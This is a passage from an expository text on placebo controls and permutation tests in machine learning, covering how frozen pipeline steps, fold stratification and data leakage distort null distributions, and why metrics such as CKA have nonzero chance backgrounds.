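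Some studies repeat nearly everything. *Spectral and Directed Connectivity EEG Markers for Classifying Alzheimer's Disease* repeated feature selection and hyperparameter tuning for each of 1,000 label permutations. In *Interpretable Machine Learning Predicts Parkinson's Disease Severity*, Andrade (2026) reran the whole nested cross-validation for each of 200 label permutations. Nested cross-validation has an outer loop that measures performance and an inner loop that tunes the model on the training part of each outer fold. With five outer folds, four inner folds and 100 tuning trials, each permutation test took about 400,000 model fits, which was feasible with 28 participants. Andrade also tried reduced sets of brain regions, which could stay frozen because they came from earlier research on movement.

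However, Andrade did not repeat model selection in each shuffle. For each of 13 sets of features, the study compared four types of model, kept the one with the best held-out R² (the share of variance explained) and ran the permutation test on that model only. This matters most for the weakest result, where clinical variables alone gave an R² of 0.023. Nine of the 200 placebo scores were at least that high, so the p-value was 10/201, or 0.0498. If each shuffle had also kept the best of four models, no placebo score could have been lower and some would probably have been higher. One more score at or above 0.023 would have raised the p-value to 0.055. The best result, an R² of 0.454, is less vulnerable because none of the 200 placebo scores reached it.

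Freezing the winner doesn't always do much harm. In *RAEGL*, Guo (2026) tested whether correcting for region or income group improves forecasts for individual countries. The main forecasting model never used those labels, so it could stay frozen. In 240 simulated datasets where the labels carried no signal, repeating the choice of correction for every shuffle gave 10 false positives, and freezing the winning correction gave 12. The search covered only six similar corrections, and Guo scored the winner on later years than those used to choose it, which probably limited how much selection could inflate its score. The type of shuffle mattered far more. Guo had given each country one label for all years, and permuting labels separately within each year gave 178 false positives.

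Guo also explains that a frozen winner is fully valid when the researcher scores it on fresh examples whose labels are independent of those used to select it. With enough data, a researcher can therefore make all the choices on one half, freeze them, and use the other half for both the real and the placebo runs. Later years from the same countries don't count as fresh, because each country keeps its region.

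### Folds that depend on the labels

Researchers often stratify their folds, giving each fold the same share of ill and healthy people. In an earlier version of the depression analysis, Alve permuted the labels but kept the folds stratified by the real labels. The placebo scores averaged 0.471 instead of 0.5. Rebuilding the folds after each permutation raised the mean to 0.499 and lowered the highest placebo score from 0.821 to 0.709, although the paper's table gives 0.490 and 0.769.

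A likely explanation is that unbalanced folds push predictions in the wrong direction. For example, if 100 people, 40 of them ill, are split into five stratified folds of 20, each fold has 8 ill people and 40% of every training set is ill. After the labels move, one fold might have 11 ill people, leaving 36% in its training set, and another might have 5, leaving 44%. A classifier with nothing to learn predicts roughly the share of ill people in its training set. It therefore predicts the lowest risk for the fold with the most ill people, and the AUROC over all folds drops below 0.5. The real run has balanced folds, so its AUROC doesn't drop for this reason.

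Alve concludes that the frozen folds exaggerated the significance of the result. The low mean supports this, but p-values depend on the highest placebo scores, and those were higher with frozen folds. So the null distribution was wrong, but it is unclear whether it would have made the p-value too low or too high.

Folds balanced on the outcome stay balanced when the features are shuffled instead of the labels, because each person keeps their outcome and their fold. If the folds are balanced on a feature, shuffling the labels keeps them balanced. Andrade balanced the folds on diagnosis, sex and age, then permuted the movement scores that the models had to predict. The folds could stay frozen because they were built without those scores. Shuffling the features would have moved the diagnoses too, and the folds would have needed rebuilding.

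*Covariance-based analysis of spindle-band EEG during declarative and non-declarative odor cueing* generated its folds once per participant and reused them in all 1,000 label permutations to make the comparison fair. Reusing the folds works if they were assigned without using the class labels, but it repeats Alve's original mistake if they were balanced by class.

### A shortcut for refitting

Some models can be refitted thousands of times with almost no compute. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) looked for benchmark contamination, where a language model has seen test questions during training. The method trains a linear probe on the model's internal activations to separate the benchmark's questions from reference questions that the model has probably not seen. Each question's label is the set it belongs to.

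Braun's probe uses ridge regression, which predicts the label of a held-out question with activations x as

xᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here X contains the activations of the training questions, y contains their labels (+1 or −1), I is the identity matrix, and λ is a penalty that keeps the probe's weights small. Everything to the left of y can be computed without the labels. Braun computes it once for each fold and multiplies it by each new set of permuted labels. This gives exactly the predictions that a newly trained probe would make, so the projection is frozen but the probe is still refitted for every shuffle.

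With 1,000 questions in each set and 2,048 activations per question, computing the projection took 6.5 seconds and 2,000 shuffles took another 2.4 seconds. Braun estimates that ordinary refitting would have taken 1.9 hours. This shortcut doesn't work for logistic regression, because its predictions are not a fixed matrix times the labels. The decision threshold also needs recomputing, because Braun sets it at the median prediction, which changes with every shuffle.

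The shortcut works only if λ doesn't depend on the labels. Braun chooses λ on an inner split of the training data, and if that choice uses the labels, the projection depends on them too. The researcher would then have to fix λ in advance or choose it again for every shuffle.

Keeping the probe fixed would have been a mistake. In Braun's simulations without contamination, resampling the questions without refitting the probe gave false positives in 3.0–8.7% of cases, compared with 2.0–2.5% for the permutation test, which refits the probe.

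A frozen part can also add random error. The probe may separate the two sets by their wording, so Braun splits the reference questions into two groups with different wording and uses the probe's accuracy on those as a baseline. The baseline depends on a random split, but Braun originally treated it as exact in the test. Across repeated splits, the baseline's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution. When Braun included this variation, the p-value of the paper's only significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

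### Shuffling at test time or before training

Whether to refit the prediction head depends on the claim. A test-time placebo shuffles the features only when scoring a model already trained on correctly paired features and targets, so it shows whether that model relies on the pairing. A retrained placebo shuffles the features before training a new model, so it shows whether the pipeline could have reached the same score without the correct pairing. The retrained placebo is the right test for a claim that new features improve prediction.

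Retraining on shuffled features and shuffling them only at test time can give very different results. In the 12-point example, the placebo effect was 1 point with retraining, but it would be −5 points if a test-time shuffle lowered accuracy to 55%. The negative figure is weak evidence about whether extra columns inflate the score.

One reason for such low scores is that the model still relies on the shuffled features as if they were informative. Suppose a well-calibrated model has an R² of 0.45, and each test example is given another example's whole row of features. The predictions are now unrelated to the outcomes, so the expected squared error is the variance of the outcomes plus the variance of the predictions. Because the model is calibrated, the variance of its predictions is 0.45 times the variance of the outcomes. R² therefore falls to 1 − 1.45 = −0.45, whereas always predicting the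 average would score 0. A model retrained on shuffled features would predict something close to the average and score about 0.

Hooker and Mentch prove a related result for one column in a linear regression. Shuffling the column at test time adds 2β²S to the total squared error on average, where β is the column's coefficient and S is the sum of its squared deviations from its mean. Removing the column and refitting the model adds only β²S if the column is uncorrelated with the others.

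The other reason is that shuffling some columns but not others creates combinations the model has never seen. Hooker and Mentch trained random forests on two features with a correlation of 0.9, where only the first affected the outcome. The training points lay along a diagonal, but shuffling the second feature spread the test points over the whole square. In the corners without training points, each tree predicted the average outcome of training points from one end of the diagonal or the other. These predictions could be far from the original ones, so the second feature looked important even though it had no effect. Neural networks' predictions in the regions without training points varied widely from one training run to the next.

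Hooker and Mentch found a similar discrepancy in real data on hourly bike rentals. Temperature seemed important when they shuffled it without retraining, but quite unimportant when they trained a new model on the shuffled data. Other features, such as the season, presumably made up for its loss. In the title of a later version of their paper, written with Zhou, they say that measuring a variable's importance "Requires at least One More Model".

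If retraining is too expensive, or the claim is about one particular trained model, the researcher can check how far shuffling moves the inputs from the training data. *TRIP* (2025) adds a column of random numbers before training a forest. It then measures how far each shuffled input is from the training points that share its leaves, and compares this with the distance after shuffling the random column. A larger distance is a sign of extrapolation.

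Another option is to limit the shuffle. One method in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* converts every feature to a normal distribution, predicts one feature from the others, then shuffles only the prediction errors and adds them back. This keeps the new values plausible, but it makes the shuffle a conditional placebo, because the shuffled feature keeps the part that the other features can predict.

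Extrapolation can also make a leakage check harder to interpret. *When to Ponder* (2026) studied a language model that continues to train on the text it is reading, which lowered its prediction loss by 14.9% on normal text. To check that the improvement did not come from seeing future words, the study shuffled the words within each text at test time. The improvement shrank to 0.8%, which is evidence against a leak that works on any text. However, shuffling also raised the loss before the extra training from 2.32 to 6.38, because the model had learned from text in its normal order, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

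*Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement* (2026) instead retrained its sentence classifier after shuffling the steps in each input. This was to check whether the classifier relied on a cue unrelated to order, such as the word "that", which was common in one class. A retrained classifier could still use such a cue, but one trained on ordered inputs might fail on shuffled ones even if the cue was all it normally needed.

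A retrained placebo should follow the same training rules as the original model, even if those rules produce different results on the shuffled data. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026) trained a small model to imitate language model agents, partly from vectors that encoded each agent's earlier reasoning. The placebo gave each agent the vectors of another agent from the same date and round, in both training and evaluation. It kept the same stopping rule but applied it to the shuffled validation data, so training could stop at a different point.

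Over three training seeds, the placebo scored 4.54 points below the real model when both predicted one step ahead from recorded history. When the models had to continue from their own predictions, the placebo scored 0.45 points above the real model and 2.69 points above a model trained without any vectors. In that setting, the vectors seem to have helped without carrying information about the right agent.

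Some studies shuffle labels only in the training data and score the model on the real test labels. *Dual-format attentional template during preparation in human visual cortex* did this 1,000 times for each participant and brain region. *Same Evidence, Different Target* also kept its test labels unchanged, and in the version that tuned regularisation strength, it repeated the tuning in every permutation. This design can give a wide null distribution when the real signal is strong and the training set is small, because the shuffled labels will by chance match the real ones slightly more or less often than expected, and the classifier may then learn the correct rule or its reverse.

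## How does leakage through frozen parts mislead a placebo control?

Leakage can raise the placebo effect, which reveals the leak, or it can raise only the real effect. In the second case, the placebo shows no sign of a problem, and the evaluator becomes more confident in a false result. Which case occurs usually depends on whether the leaking step runs again on the shuffled data.

### Three placebos for 5,000 random features

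A standard statistics textbook simulates 50 examples, 25 in each of two classes, with 5,000 features that are random numbers unrelated to the class. No classifier can beat 50% accuracy on new examples. The simulation picks the 100 features that correlate best with the labels across all 50 examples, then cross-validates a classifier using only these features. The classifier gives each held-out example the label of its nearest neighbour in the training data. Over 50 simulations, the average accuracy is 97%.

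Cross-validation fails here because the held-out examples helped to choose the features. With 50 examples, the correlation between a random feature and the labels has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the best 100 of 5,000 features will have correlations of about 0.3 or more by chance. These chance correlations also appear in the held-out examples. In ten examples drawn at random, the chosen features had an average correlation of 0.28 with the labels, compared with about zero when the features were chosen using only the other examples.

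The textbook doesn't include placebo runs, but their expected results follow from the design. Suppose the researcher shuffles the labels and repeats everything, including the selection from all 50 examples. The original labels were random, so the shuffled ones are just another random set, and the placebo accuracy will also average 97%. The researcher then knows that the pipeline scores this well without any signal.

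Now suppose the researcher saves the list of 100 features and shuffles the labels afterwards. Each example keeps the same nearest neighbour, because the features and folds haven't changed, but the neighbour's label is now random. Of the other 49 examples, 24 share the example's label, so the expected accuracy is 24/49, or 49%. The real effect is 47 points above chance and the placebo effect is about −1 point. With 999 shuffles, the p-value would almost certainly be 0.001, the smallest possible, even though the data contain no signal.

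If the researcher selects the features inside each training fold, the real and placebo runs both score at chance.

| Feature selection | Average real accuracy | Average placebo accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| On all 50 examples, repeated after each shuffle | 97% | 97% |
| On all 50 examples with the real labels, then frozen | 97% | 49% |
| Inside each training fold, repeated after each shuffle | About 50% | About 50% |

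In code, the first two rows differ only in whether the selection step runs inside the loop over shuffles or before it. If a researcher moves the step out of the loop to save time, the placebo will no longer reveal the leak.

The placebo in the first row scores 97%, which leaves almost no room for a genuine signal to raise the real score. The comparison would therefore look much the same if some of the features did carry information. The placebo shows that the pipeline is broken, and the researcher has to repair it before learning anything about the features.

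The textbook tests selection inside the folds on 50 simulated datasets, using 20 examples, 500 random features and a classifier with one feature and one cut-off. The average cross-validated error was about 50%, as it should be with random features. A feature that separates all the examples well can still fail on a held-out fifth of them, because the cut-off is refitted without that fifth. For one feature, the cut-off fitted to all 20 examples classified four of them correctly, but the cut-off fitted to the other 16 got two of those four wrong.

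The same mistake has affected published research. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* describes how, in 2002, Ambroise and McLachlan re-examined classifiers for data with fewer than 100 samples and 2,000 to 7,000 features. With feature selection outside the cross-validation, error rates were close to zero, but they were 15–20% higher on samples not used in the selection. In one case, the error was still zero after Ambroise and McLachlan scrambled the class labels. They must have selected features using the scrambled labels, or the placebo's accuracy would have fallen to chance.

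Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues (2023), in *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines*, cite a more recent study that reported 91% accuracy in predicting suicidality in young people from brain scans. The study was later retracted because its feature selection was prone to leakage.

### Y-randomization in chemistry

Chemists have had the same problem with models that predict a property of a compound, such as toxicity, from numerical descriptors of its structure. They often choose a few descriptors from a large pool and fit a linear regression. To check the result, they shuffle the property values (y) and build new models. *y-Randomization and its variants in QSPR/QSAR* (2007) defines the method as building the new models from the original pool by the original procedure, so refitting the regression with the descriptors already chosen would not qualify.

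Suppose a chemist has 31 compounds and a pool of 50 independent descriptors, none of which is related to toxicity. A descriptor chosen in advance will have an r² of about 0.03 on average, while the best of the 50 will typically reach about 0.19. If the chemist reports that best descriptor's r² of 0.19 on the unshuffled data, then shuffles toxicity with the descriptor frozen, the placebo r² will average 0.03 and the descriptor will seem to predict toxicity. Searching the whole pool again after each shuffle would give placebo values around 0.19.

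The 2007 study also replaced the real descriptors with random numbers and selected from those. The highest r² was larger on average than with real descriptors and shuffled property values. Using random numbers removes the correlations between descriptors, as shuffling each column separately does, and this makes a good fit by chance more likely. The study recommends comparing a model's r² with both values where possible. A model that beats only the lower value, from shuffled property values, is harder to judge, but that value seems the fairer comparison because the shuffling keeps the real correlations between descriptors.

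Papers often omit the values of the descriptors that the model didn't use, so a reader can't repeat the original search. With only the published data, the reader can run just the frozen placebo, which is too lenient. The random-number version avoids this problem because it needs only the number of compounds, the size of the descriptor pool and the number of descriptors chosen. The 2007 study applied its tests to several recently published models, and some failed.

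### A new score tested against older predictors

Leakage is harder to notice when the frozen part is a finished score. In *A Study of Pre-Validation*, Höfling and Tibshirani (2008) used data on 78 breast cancer patients with measurements of 4,918 genes. An earlier team had selected the 70 genes that correlated best with prognosis and combined them into a prediction of good or poor prognosis. Höfling and Tibshirani put this prediction into a regression with six clinical predictors, such as age and tumour size, to see whether the genes added anything.

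When all 78 patients contributed to the gene score, its coefficient had a highly significant z-score of 3.75. But each patient's own outcome had helped to build that patient's score. Shuffling the finished scores among the patients would not reveal this leakage, because the shuffled scores would add almost nothing to the clinical predictors, while the real ones would keep their z-score of 3.75.

Pre-validation removes most of this advantage. The researcher divides the patients into, say, ten groups, selects the genes and builds the score using nine of them, and then applies the score to the tenth. Repeating this for each group gives every patient a score built without their own outcome. The researcher then enters these scores into one regression with the clinical predictors. Pre-validation reduced the z-score from 3.75 to 2.17. When a penalised regression was used to combine the genes instead,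 the z-score fell from 3.88 to 1.10, which is not significant.

Even pre-validated scores don't behave quite like scores from an outside study. Höfling and Tibshirani prove in a simplified case that the usual significance test is still biased, presumably because each patient's outcome helps to build the other patients' scores. They propose a permutation test instead. Over 100 random divisions of the patients, the usual test for the 70-gene score gave an average p-value of 0.046, while three versions of the permutation test gave 0.050, 0.095 and 0.139. The first is close to the usual test's result, so the bias may be small here, but the evidence that the genes add anything is much weaker than a z-score of 3.75 suggests.

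### Duplicates and related records

A shuffle can also hide leakage by separating records that belong together. Suppose a dataset contains 50 patients, each entered twice by mistake, with random features and random diagnoses. If one copy is always in the training data when the other is in the test data, a nearest-neighbour classifier gets 100% right. Shuffling the diagnoses among the 100 records gives the two copies different diagnoses about half the time, so the placebo accuracy is about 50%. If the shuffle instead gives both copies of each patient the same diagnosis, the placebo accuracy is 100%, which exposes the leak.

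Relatives and repeated measurements are like imperfect copies. The Human Connectome Project, a large collection of brain scans, includes twins and other siblings, whose brains resemble each other. Sasse and colleagues predicted three psychological scores from these scans. The predictions were generally less accurate when the team kept each family entirely in either the training set or the test set.

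*Beyond Perfect Scores* (Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis, 2026) presents a test for biomedical datasets with many measurements from few sources, called buckets, such as thousands of images of bacteria from ten strains. All the images in a bucket have the same label. The test shuffles labels among buckets, then trains and tests a new model for each arrangement. The p-value is the share of arrangements, including the real one, that score at least as well as the real one. High accuracy with a high p-value means models trained on arbitrary bucket labels do about as well.

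The first test of the method used images of handwritten digits. The buckets were the ten digits, and the task was to separate 0–4 from 5–9. A small convolutional network got 98.5% right, but the p-value was 0.91. The test images show the same ten digits as the training images, so the network can learn almost any division of them into two groups. Rotating one group of digits by about 10 degrees raised accuracy only to 99.7% but lowered the p-value to 0.008.

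There are 252 ways to give five of ten digits one label and five the other, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/252, or 0.004. Many of the strongest results had a p-value of 0.008, or 2/252. Swapping the two labels leaves the task unchanged, so one other arrangement should score about as well as the real one.

The results on bacteria are more worrying, because accuracy barely indicated whether a result was significant. A model that predicted antibiotic resistance from images of ten strains was 72% accurate, with a p-value of 0.31, while one that distinguished two species was 77% accurate, with a p-value of 0.048. On another dataset, a simple network separated resistant from susceptible *Staphylococcus aureus* with 80.2% accuracy, but the p-value was 0.80, meaning that labels assigned without regard to resistance usually gave at least the same accuracy.

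The last result, and similar ones with two other networks, do not justify Wadduwage and colleagues' conclusion that the measurements contain no signal of resistance. The data came from five strains, which allow only ten arrangements, so no result could have had a p-value below 0.1. The test can also miss signals that certainly exist. When the team repeated the digit experiment with a small transformer, the p-value was below 0.05 for only two of the nine rotation angles. If a model can recognise every bucket, the placebo scores are already so high that a real signal can add little to them.

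The test is therefore better for showing that an accuracy figure can't be trusted than for showing that there is no signal. To estimate how well a model would work on a new strain, the researcher has to keep all the images of each strain in the same fold.

### When refitting the model is not enough

*bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) describes an R package that builds leakage-resistant pipelines for biomedical data and audits their results. Its permutation test has two versions. The fast version trains the model once and shuffles the labels against its fixed predictions, while the slow version trains a new model for every shuffle. The package uses the slow version by default when it has the stored data and model settings it needs.

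Korkmaz measured the fast version in simulations without signal or leakage. At a nominal 5% level, it gave false positives in 7.8% of datasets overall, and in 10.5% of those with 100 features. Korkmaz says refitting brings the rate down to the nominal level, but did not test this in the main simulations, where refitting would have increased the running time from 75 minutes to more than 100 hours.

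The excess is small compared with the effect of a leak. In some simulations, Korkmaz added a noisy copy of the outcome to the features. The average AUROC was about 0.99 although the other features were pure noise. The fast test was significant in every one of these datasets, compared with 84% of the datasets with a genuine signal and no leakage. Korkmaz counts the results with leakage as successful detections, because only leakage could have produced an effect. A researcher with real data wouldn't know that, and would probably take the same p-value as proof that the features work.

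Refitting the model wouldn't solve this problem. The leaked column still contains the real labels after shuffling, so it is useless to a model trained on the shuffled ones. To expose the leak, the researcher must rerun the code that created the column, using the shuffled labels. The column then contains a noisy copy of the shuffled labels, and the placebo AUROC also rises to about 0.99.

Sometimes a leak comes from how people recorded the data, so there is no code to rerun. Sasse and colleagues describe radiologists who note the size and position of an abnormality while they label images as healthy or diseased. A model trained on the images and the notes will score well in cross-validation, but the notes won't exist when a hospital uses the model on a new patient. Shuffling the inputs breaks the link between the notes and the diagnoses, so the placebo control doesn't reveal the leak. The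 researcher can find it only by asking how and when each feature was created.

Korkmaz also compared pipelines on ovarian cancer data, predicting three-year survival from gene activity in 2,015 samples from 14 studies. The careful pipeline tested each study with a model trained on the others, and had an AUROC of 0.610. A deliberately leaky one split the samples at random and added three suspect features, including a noisy copy of the outcome. Its AUROC was 0.810. Both had placebo scores centred near 0.5 and a p-value of 0.002, the smallest possible with 500 shuffles. The gap between the real and placebo scores was 0.101 for the careful pipeline and 0.301 for the leaky one, so anyone who used this gap to choose between them would have preferred the leaky one.

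Changing one step at a time was more informative. Removing a filter that kept only the top 100 genes raised the AUROC from 0.610 to 0.682, which isn't a sign of leakage. Splitting samples at random instead of by study then raised it to 0.717, and finally adding the suspect features raised it to 0.810. The changes might have had different effects in another order, but the comparison shows where to look for leakage.

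Automatic scans can miss leaks too. The package flags any single feature whose association with the outcome exceeds 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it didn't flag the noisy copy of the outcome, which scored only 0.54. A scan of all the features together gave a p-value of 0.0099 for the leaky pipeline and 0.27 for the careful one. However, in simulations with a genuine signal, this joint scan was significant even without leakage, so a significant result doesn't prove that there is a leak.

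### Encoders, normalisation and harmonisation

Researchers often fine-tune an encoder on their own data and then cross-validate a small classifier on its output. If the fine-tuning used the outcomes of all the examples, the output for a test example may already reflect its outcome. Shuffling the finished vectors won't reveal this leak, because the placebo will score near chance, as it does with the frozen list of 100 features. If the researcher instead repeats the fine-tuning for each shuffle, a large network can memorise the shuffled pairs too, so a leak will raise the placebo's score. A few reruns may be enough, because five placebos that all score 90% would show the leak without a significance test.

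Training an encoder without outcomes avoids this extra computing time. Wadduwage and colleagues trained and froze such an encoder for one of their resistance tasks, which cut the permutation test from almost 11 hours to about 23 minutes. Accuracy also fell from 79.9% to 72.0%, so the faster test applied to a different, weaker pipeline.

Normalising the training and test data together is a different kind of leak, because it need not involve the outcomes. The normalised features are the same in the real and placebo runs, and the shuffled labels are unrelated to them. The placebo therefore scores at chance whether or not the researcher reruns the normalisation. It is still a valid check on whether an effect exists, but the estimated size of the real effect may be wrong. Korkmaz cites work by Moscovich and Rosset showing that preprocessing can bias cross-validation even when it ignores the outcomes.

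Sasse and colleagues point out that normalising the test data separately is also a mistake. If the researcher subtracts the test set's own average from each feature, the result for one patient depends on who else is in the test set. If there is only one patient, every feature becomes zero. Separate normalisation can lower the real score as well as raise it. For example, if a test set contains only ill people with high values of a blood marker, subtracting their average makes those values look ordinary.

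Harmonisation adjusts measurements from different scanners or hospitals to make them comparable. Some methods take the outcome as an input so that they don't remove differences related to it, and the adjusted features of a test example then depend on its outcome. If the researcher harmonises the data once and shuffles afterwards, the placebo won't benefit from this leak. Repeating the harmonisation with the shuffled outcomes gives the placebo the same advantage as the real run.

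A researcher can check directly for any leak of test outcomes through code, without a null distribution. The researcher replaces the outcomes of one test fold with random values before the first step of the pipeline, reruns everything with the same folds and seeds, and compares the predictions for that fold with the originals. If they differ, some step has used the test outcomes.

| Route | When the placebo is misleadingly clean | Practical check |
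|---|---|---|
| Feature selection on all the data | The list of features stays frozen | Replace the test outcomes before selection and see whether the predictions change |
| Encoder fine-tuned on the real pairs | The encoder's output stays frozen | Score examples that played no part in the fine-tuning, or fine-tune again on a few shuffles |
| Normalisation that includes test data | The real score has the wrong size, whatever the researcher reruns | Use only training averages and predict one test example at a time |
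| Harmonisation that uses outcomes | The harmonised data stay frozen | Delete the test outcomes and see whether the pipeline still runs |
| Duplicates | The shuffle gives copies separate labels | Search for nearly identical rows across the split, remove them and score again |
| Several records from one person | The shuffle moves records individually | Look for people with records on both sides of the split, then keep each person in one fold |
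| Shared laboratory batch | The shuffle scatters each batch | Hold out whole batches, and try to predict the outcome from the batch alone |
| Feature recorded after the outcome | Always, if there is no code to rerun | Find out when each feature becomes available, and score again without any that come too late |

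## Why is the placebo effect often not zero?

Even a pipeline without errors can have a placebo effect above zero, because some metrics give unrelated data a positive score. The average of these scores is the placebo background. It often differs between the things a researcher wants to compare, such as small and large models, so a difference in raw scores may mostly reflect a difference in background.

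### Chance similarity in wide representations

For some metrics, the background follows from a short calculation. One group of metrics compares two neural networks' representations, the lists of numbers that each network computes internally for the same examples. Researchers have used these metrics to test the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues' 2024 proposal that the representations of increasingly capable models are converging, even if one model processes images and the other text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that much of the evidence came from backgrounds that grow with model size.

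Many of these metrics start from the covariance between each column of one representation and each column of the other. Suppose the two representations are independent, cover the same n examples, and have d_x and d_y columns, each with variance 1.

1. Each true covariance is zero, but the covariance in the sample varies around zero with a variance of 1/(n − 1).
2. The metric squares the covariances, so positive and negative ones don't cancel. Each square averages 1/(n − 1).
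3. There are d_x × d_y of them, so the expected total is d_x d_y/(n − 1).

With 1,024 examples and 1,024 columns on each side, the total is about 1,025, even though the representations are unrelated. Doubling the number of columns on both sides quadruples the total.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used metric, divides this total by matching quantities for each representation alone, so that identical representations score 1. If both have d independent Gaussian columns, the background is about d/(n + d), which is close to d/n for narrow representations and approaches 1 for very wide ones.

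The chance level of nearest-neighbour overlap does not depend on how wide the representations are. For each example, the researcher finds the k closest other examples in each representation and calculates the share that appear in both lists. If the representations are unrelated, the second list is a random choice of k from the other n − 1 examples, so each example on the first list has a k/(n − 1) chance of being on the second.

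The first three rows of the table cover the range of widths in Gröger and colleagues' main experiment, which used 1,024 examples and k = 10.

| Columns (d) | Examples (n) | Background CKA | Background neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 1,024 | 0.16 | 0.010 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.010 |
| 8,192 | 1,024 | 0.89 | 0.010 |
| 8,192 | 102,400 | 0.07 | 0.0001 |

Real networks have correlated columns and behave as if they had fewer columns, so their CKA backgrounds are lower than these. Someone who compares wider and wider models on the same 1,024 examples will still see CKA rise, even if the models have nothing in common. Gröger and colleagues show that width also inflates the score when the representations do share a signal.

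### The best of many layers

Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two networks should match, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. The more pairs they compare, the higher that score tends to be by chance.

Suppose the chance scores have mean μ and spread σ, with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The probability that a given pair of layers scores more than t above μ is at most exp(−t²/2σ²), so the probability that at least one of M pairs does is at most M exp(−t²/2σ²). This bound drops below 1 only when t exceeds σ√(2 ln M), so the expected maximum grows no faster than roughly the square root of log M. For two networks with 12 layers each (M = 144), √(2 ln M) is 3.2, and for two with 80 layers each (M = 6,400) it is 4.2. Searching 44 times as many pairs therefore adds about one σ, and probably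 less, because neighbouring layers resemble each other. The increase is small but always favours deeper models, which also tend to be wider.

The search for the highest-scoring pair of layers has to be repeated after every shuffle, like feature selection. Gröger and colleagues permute the examples of one network, compare all pairs of layers again and keep the highest score. They apply the same permutation to every layer of that network, which preserves the resemblance between its layers. In their simulations, correcting each pair separately and then taking the maximum still gave inflated scores.

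They then turn the result into a calibrated score. The researcher puts the real maximum and the K placebo maxima in order and takes the value at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up, as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles and α = 0.05, this is the 191st of 201 values. The calibrated score is

max[(T − τ)/(T_max − τ), 0]

where T is the real maximum and T_max is the highest value the metric can take, usually 1. For example, if a narrow pair of models scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.15, its calibrated score is 0.15/0.85, or 0.18. If a wide pair scores 0.90 with a threshold of 0.89, its calibrated score is 0.01/0.11, or 0.09. The wide pair has three times the raw score but half the calibrated one. A calibrated score of zero doesn't prove that there is no similarity, because τ is near the top of the null distribution and a weak similarity may not reach it.

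Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, using images and their accompanying text. Raw CKA rose with the size of the language model, as earlier work had reported. After calibration, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for a metric based on Procrustes distance, which measures how far apart two representations remain after the best possible rotation, and stayed near 0.85 for nearest-neighbour overlap. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which examples are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry. A correlation of 0.45 is still moderate, so the trend in CKA seems to have weakened rather than disappeared.

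*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same calibration but disputes this conclusion. Unlike CKA, neighbour overlap looks only at nearby examples and ignores exact distances. To separate these two differences, the paper joins all the examples in each representation by the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links that two trees share. This score was significant for all 204 pairings, and its Spearman correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968. When shared links also had to have similar lengths, so strictly that a 1% difference cut a link's weight by almost two-thirds, both scores fell to less than 6% of their original values. The paper concludes that models' representations match in which examples are related, both locally and globally, but much less in the distances between them.

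The result on distances is convincing, but the spanning tree is a less global measure than it sounds. It always links each example to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are local. A high correlation with neighbour overlap is therefore not surprising.

### Eight measures on mismatched images

Shuffling shows whether a metric has a background, but researchers also need to know what value the metric gives unrelated data. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, Armenta (2026) compared image classifiers with copies whose neurons had been rescaled without changing the outputs. As a control, Armenta mismatched the images between the originals and the copies and recalculated eight measures for three networks. Three measures returned to about zero, and five did not.

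| Measure | Value on mismatched images | Value that means no relation |
|---|---|---|
| Debiased CKA | 0.00002 to 0.0005 | 0 |
| Representational similarity analysis | −0.006 to −0.003 | 0 |
| Distance correlation | 0.000 to 0.024 | 0 |
| Angular CKA | 1.570 to 1.571 | π/2, about 1.571 |
| Bures similarity | 0.264 to 0.294 | 0 |
| Procrustes distance | 484 to 1,109 | No fixed value |
| Soft-matching distance | 17 to 54 | No fixed value |
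| Output divergence | 0.197 to 0.630 | No fixed value |

Only one of the five non-zero results, Bures similarity, is clearly a background level. Angular CKA is the arccosine of CKA, so it should be 1.571 for unrelated data, which has a CKA of 0. The other three measures increase as the representations or outputs differ more, so they should be well above zero when the images don't match.

Bures similarity is based on the sum of the singular values of the cross-covariance matrix. Singular values can't be negative, so chance covariances add up here too, and Armenta did not correct for this. Debiased CKA includes a correction, which is why it returned to zero when ordinary CKA would not have. Armenta found Bures similarities of 0.478 to 0.595 between different architectures, and warns that this background limits what can be concluded from these values.

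The control used 2,048 images and the main comparisons used 25,000, so the background for the main comparisons is probably lower. For the distances, the difference in sample size can reverse the result. The Procrustes distance for one network was 484 on 2,048 mismatched images and 777 on 25,000 matched ones, as if mismatching had made the representations more alike. This distance grows with the square root of the number of images, so the mismatched distance would be about 1,690 with 25,000 images.

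### Repeating a run that failed

Randomness in the system under test can also produce a placebo effect. In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a robot policy, a network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. When the robot stalled, a second network took control for 40 steps and then handed it back. They asked how many failed attempts this correction could rescue.

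The placebo was a rerun of the same simulated scene without any correction. Sheng and colleagues ran each of the four tasks 972 times with the correction and 972 times without it.

| Task | Failures that succeed with correction | Failures that succeed on a plain rerun | Change in overall success rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a block with a hammer | 63.5% | 43.2% | +13.5 |
| Rotate a QR code | 40.7% | 43.3% | +0.6 |
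| Place an object to the left | 22.5% | 20.8% | +2.3 |
| Place an object to the right | 21.5% | 21.5% | −0.8 |

Without the placebo, the correction would seem to rescue between a fifth and two-thirds of failures on every task. Compared with the plain rerun, the correction had a detectable effect only on the hammer task, where it rescued 20.4 percentage points more of the failures.

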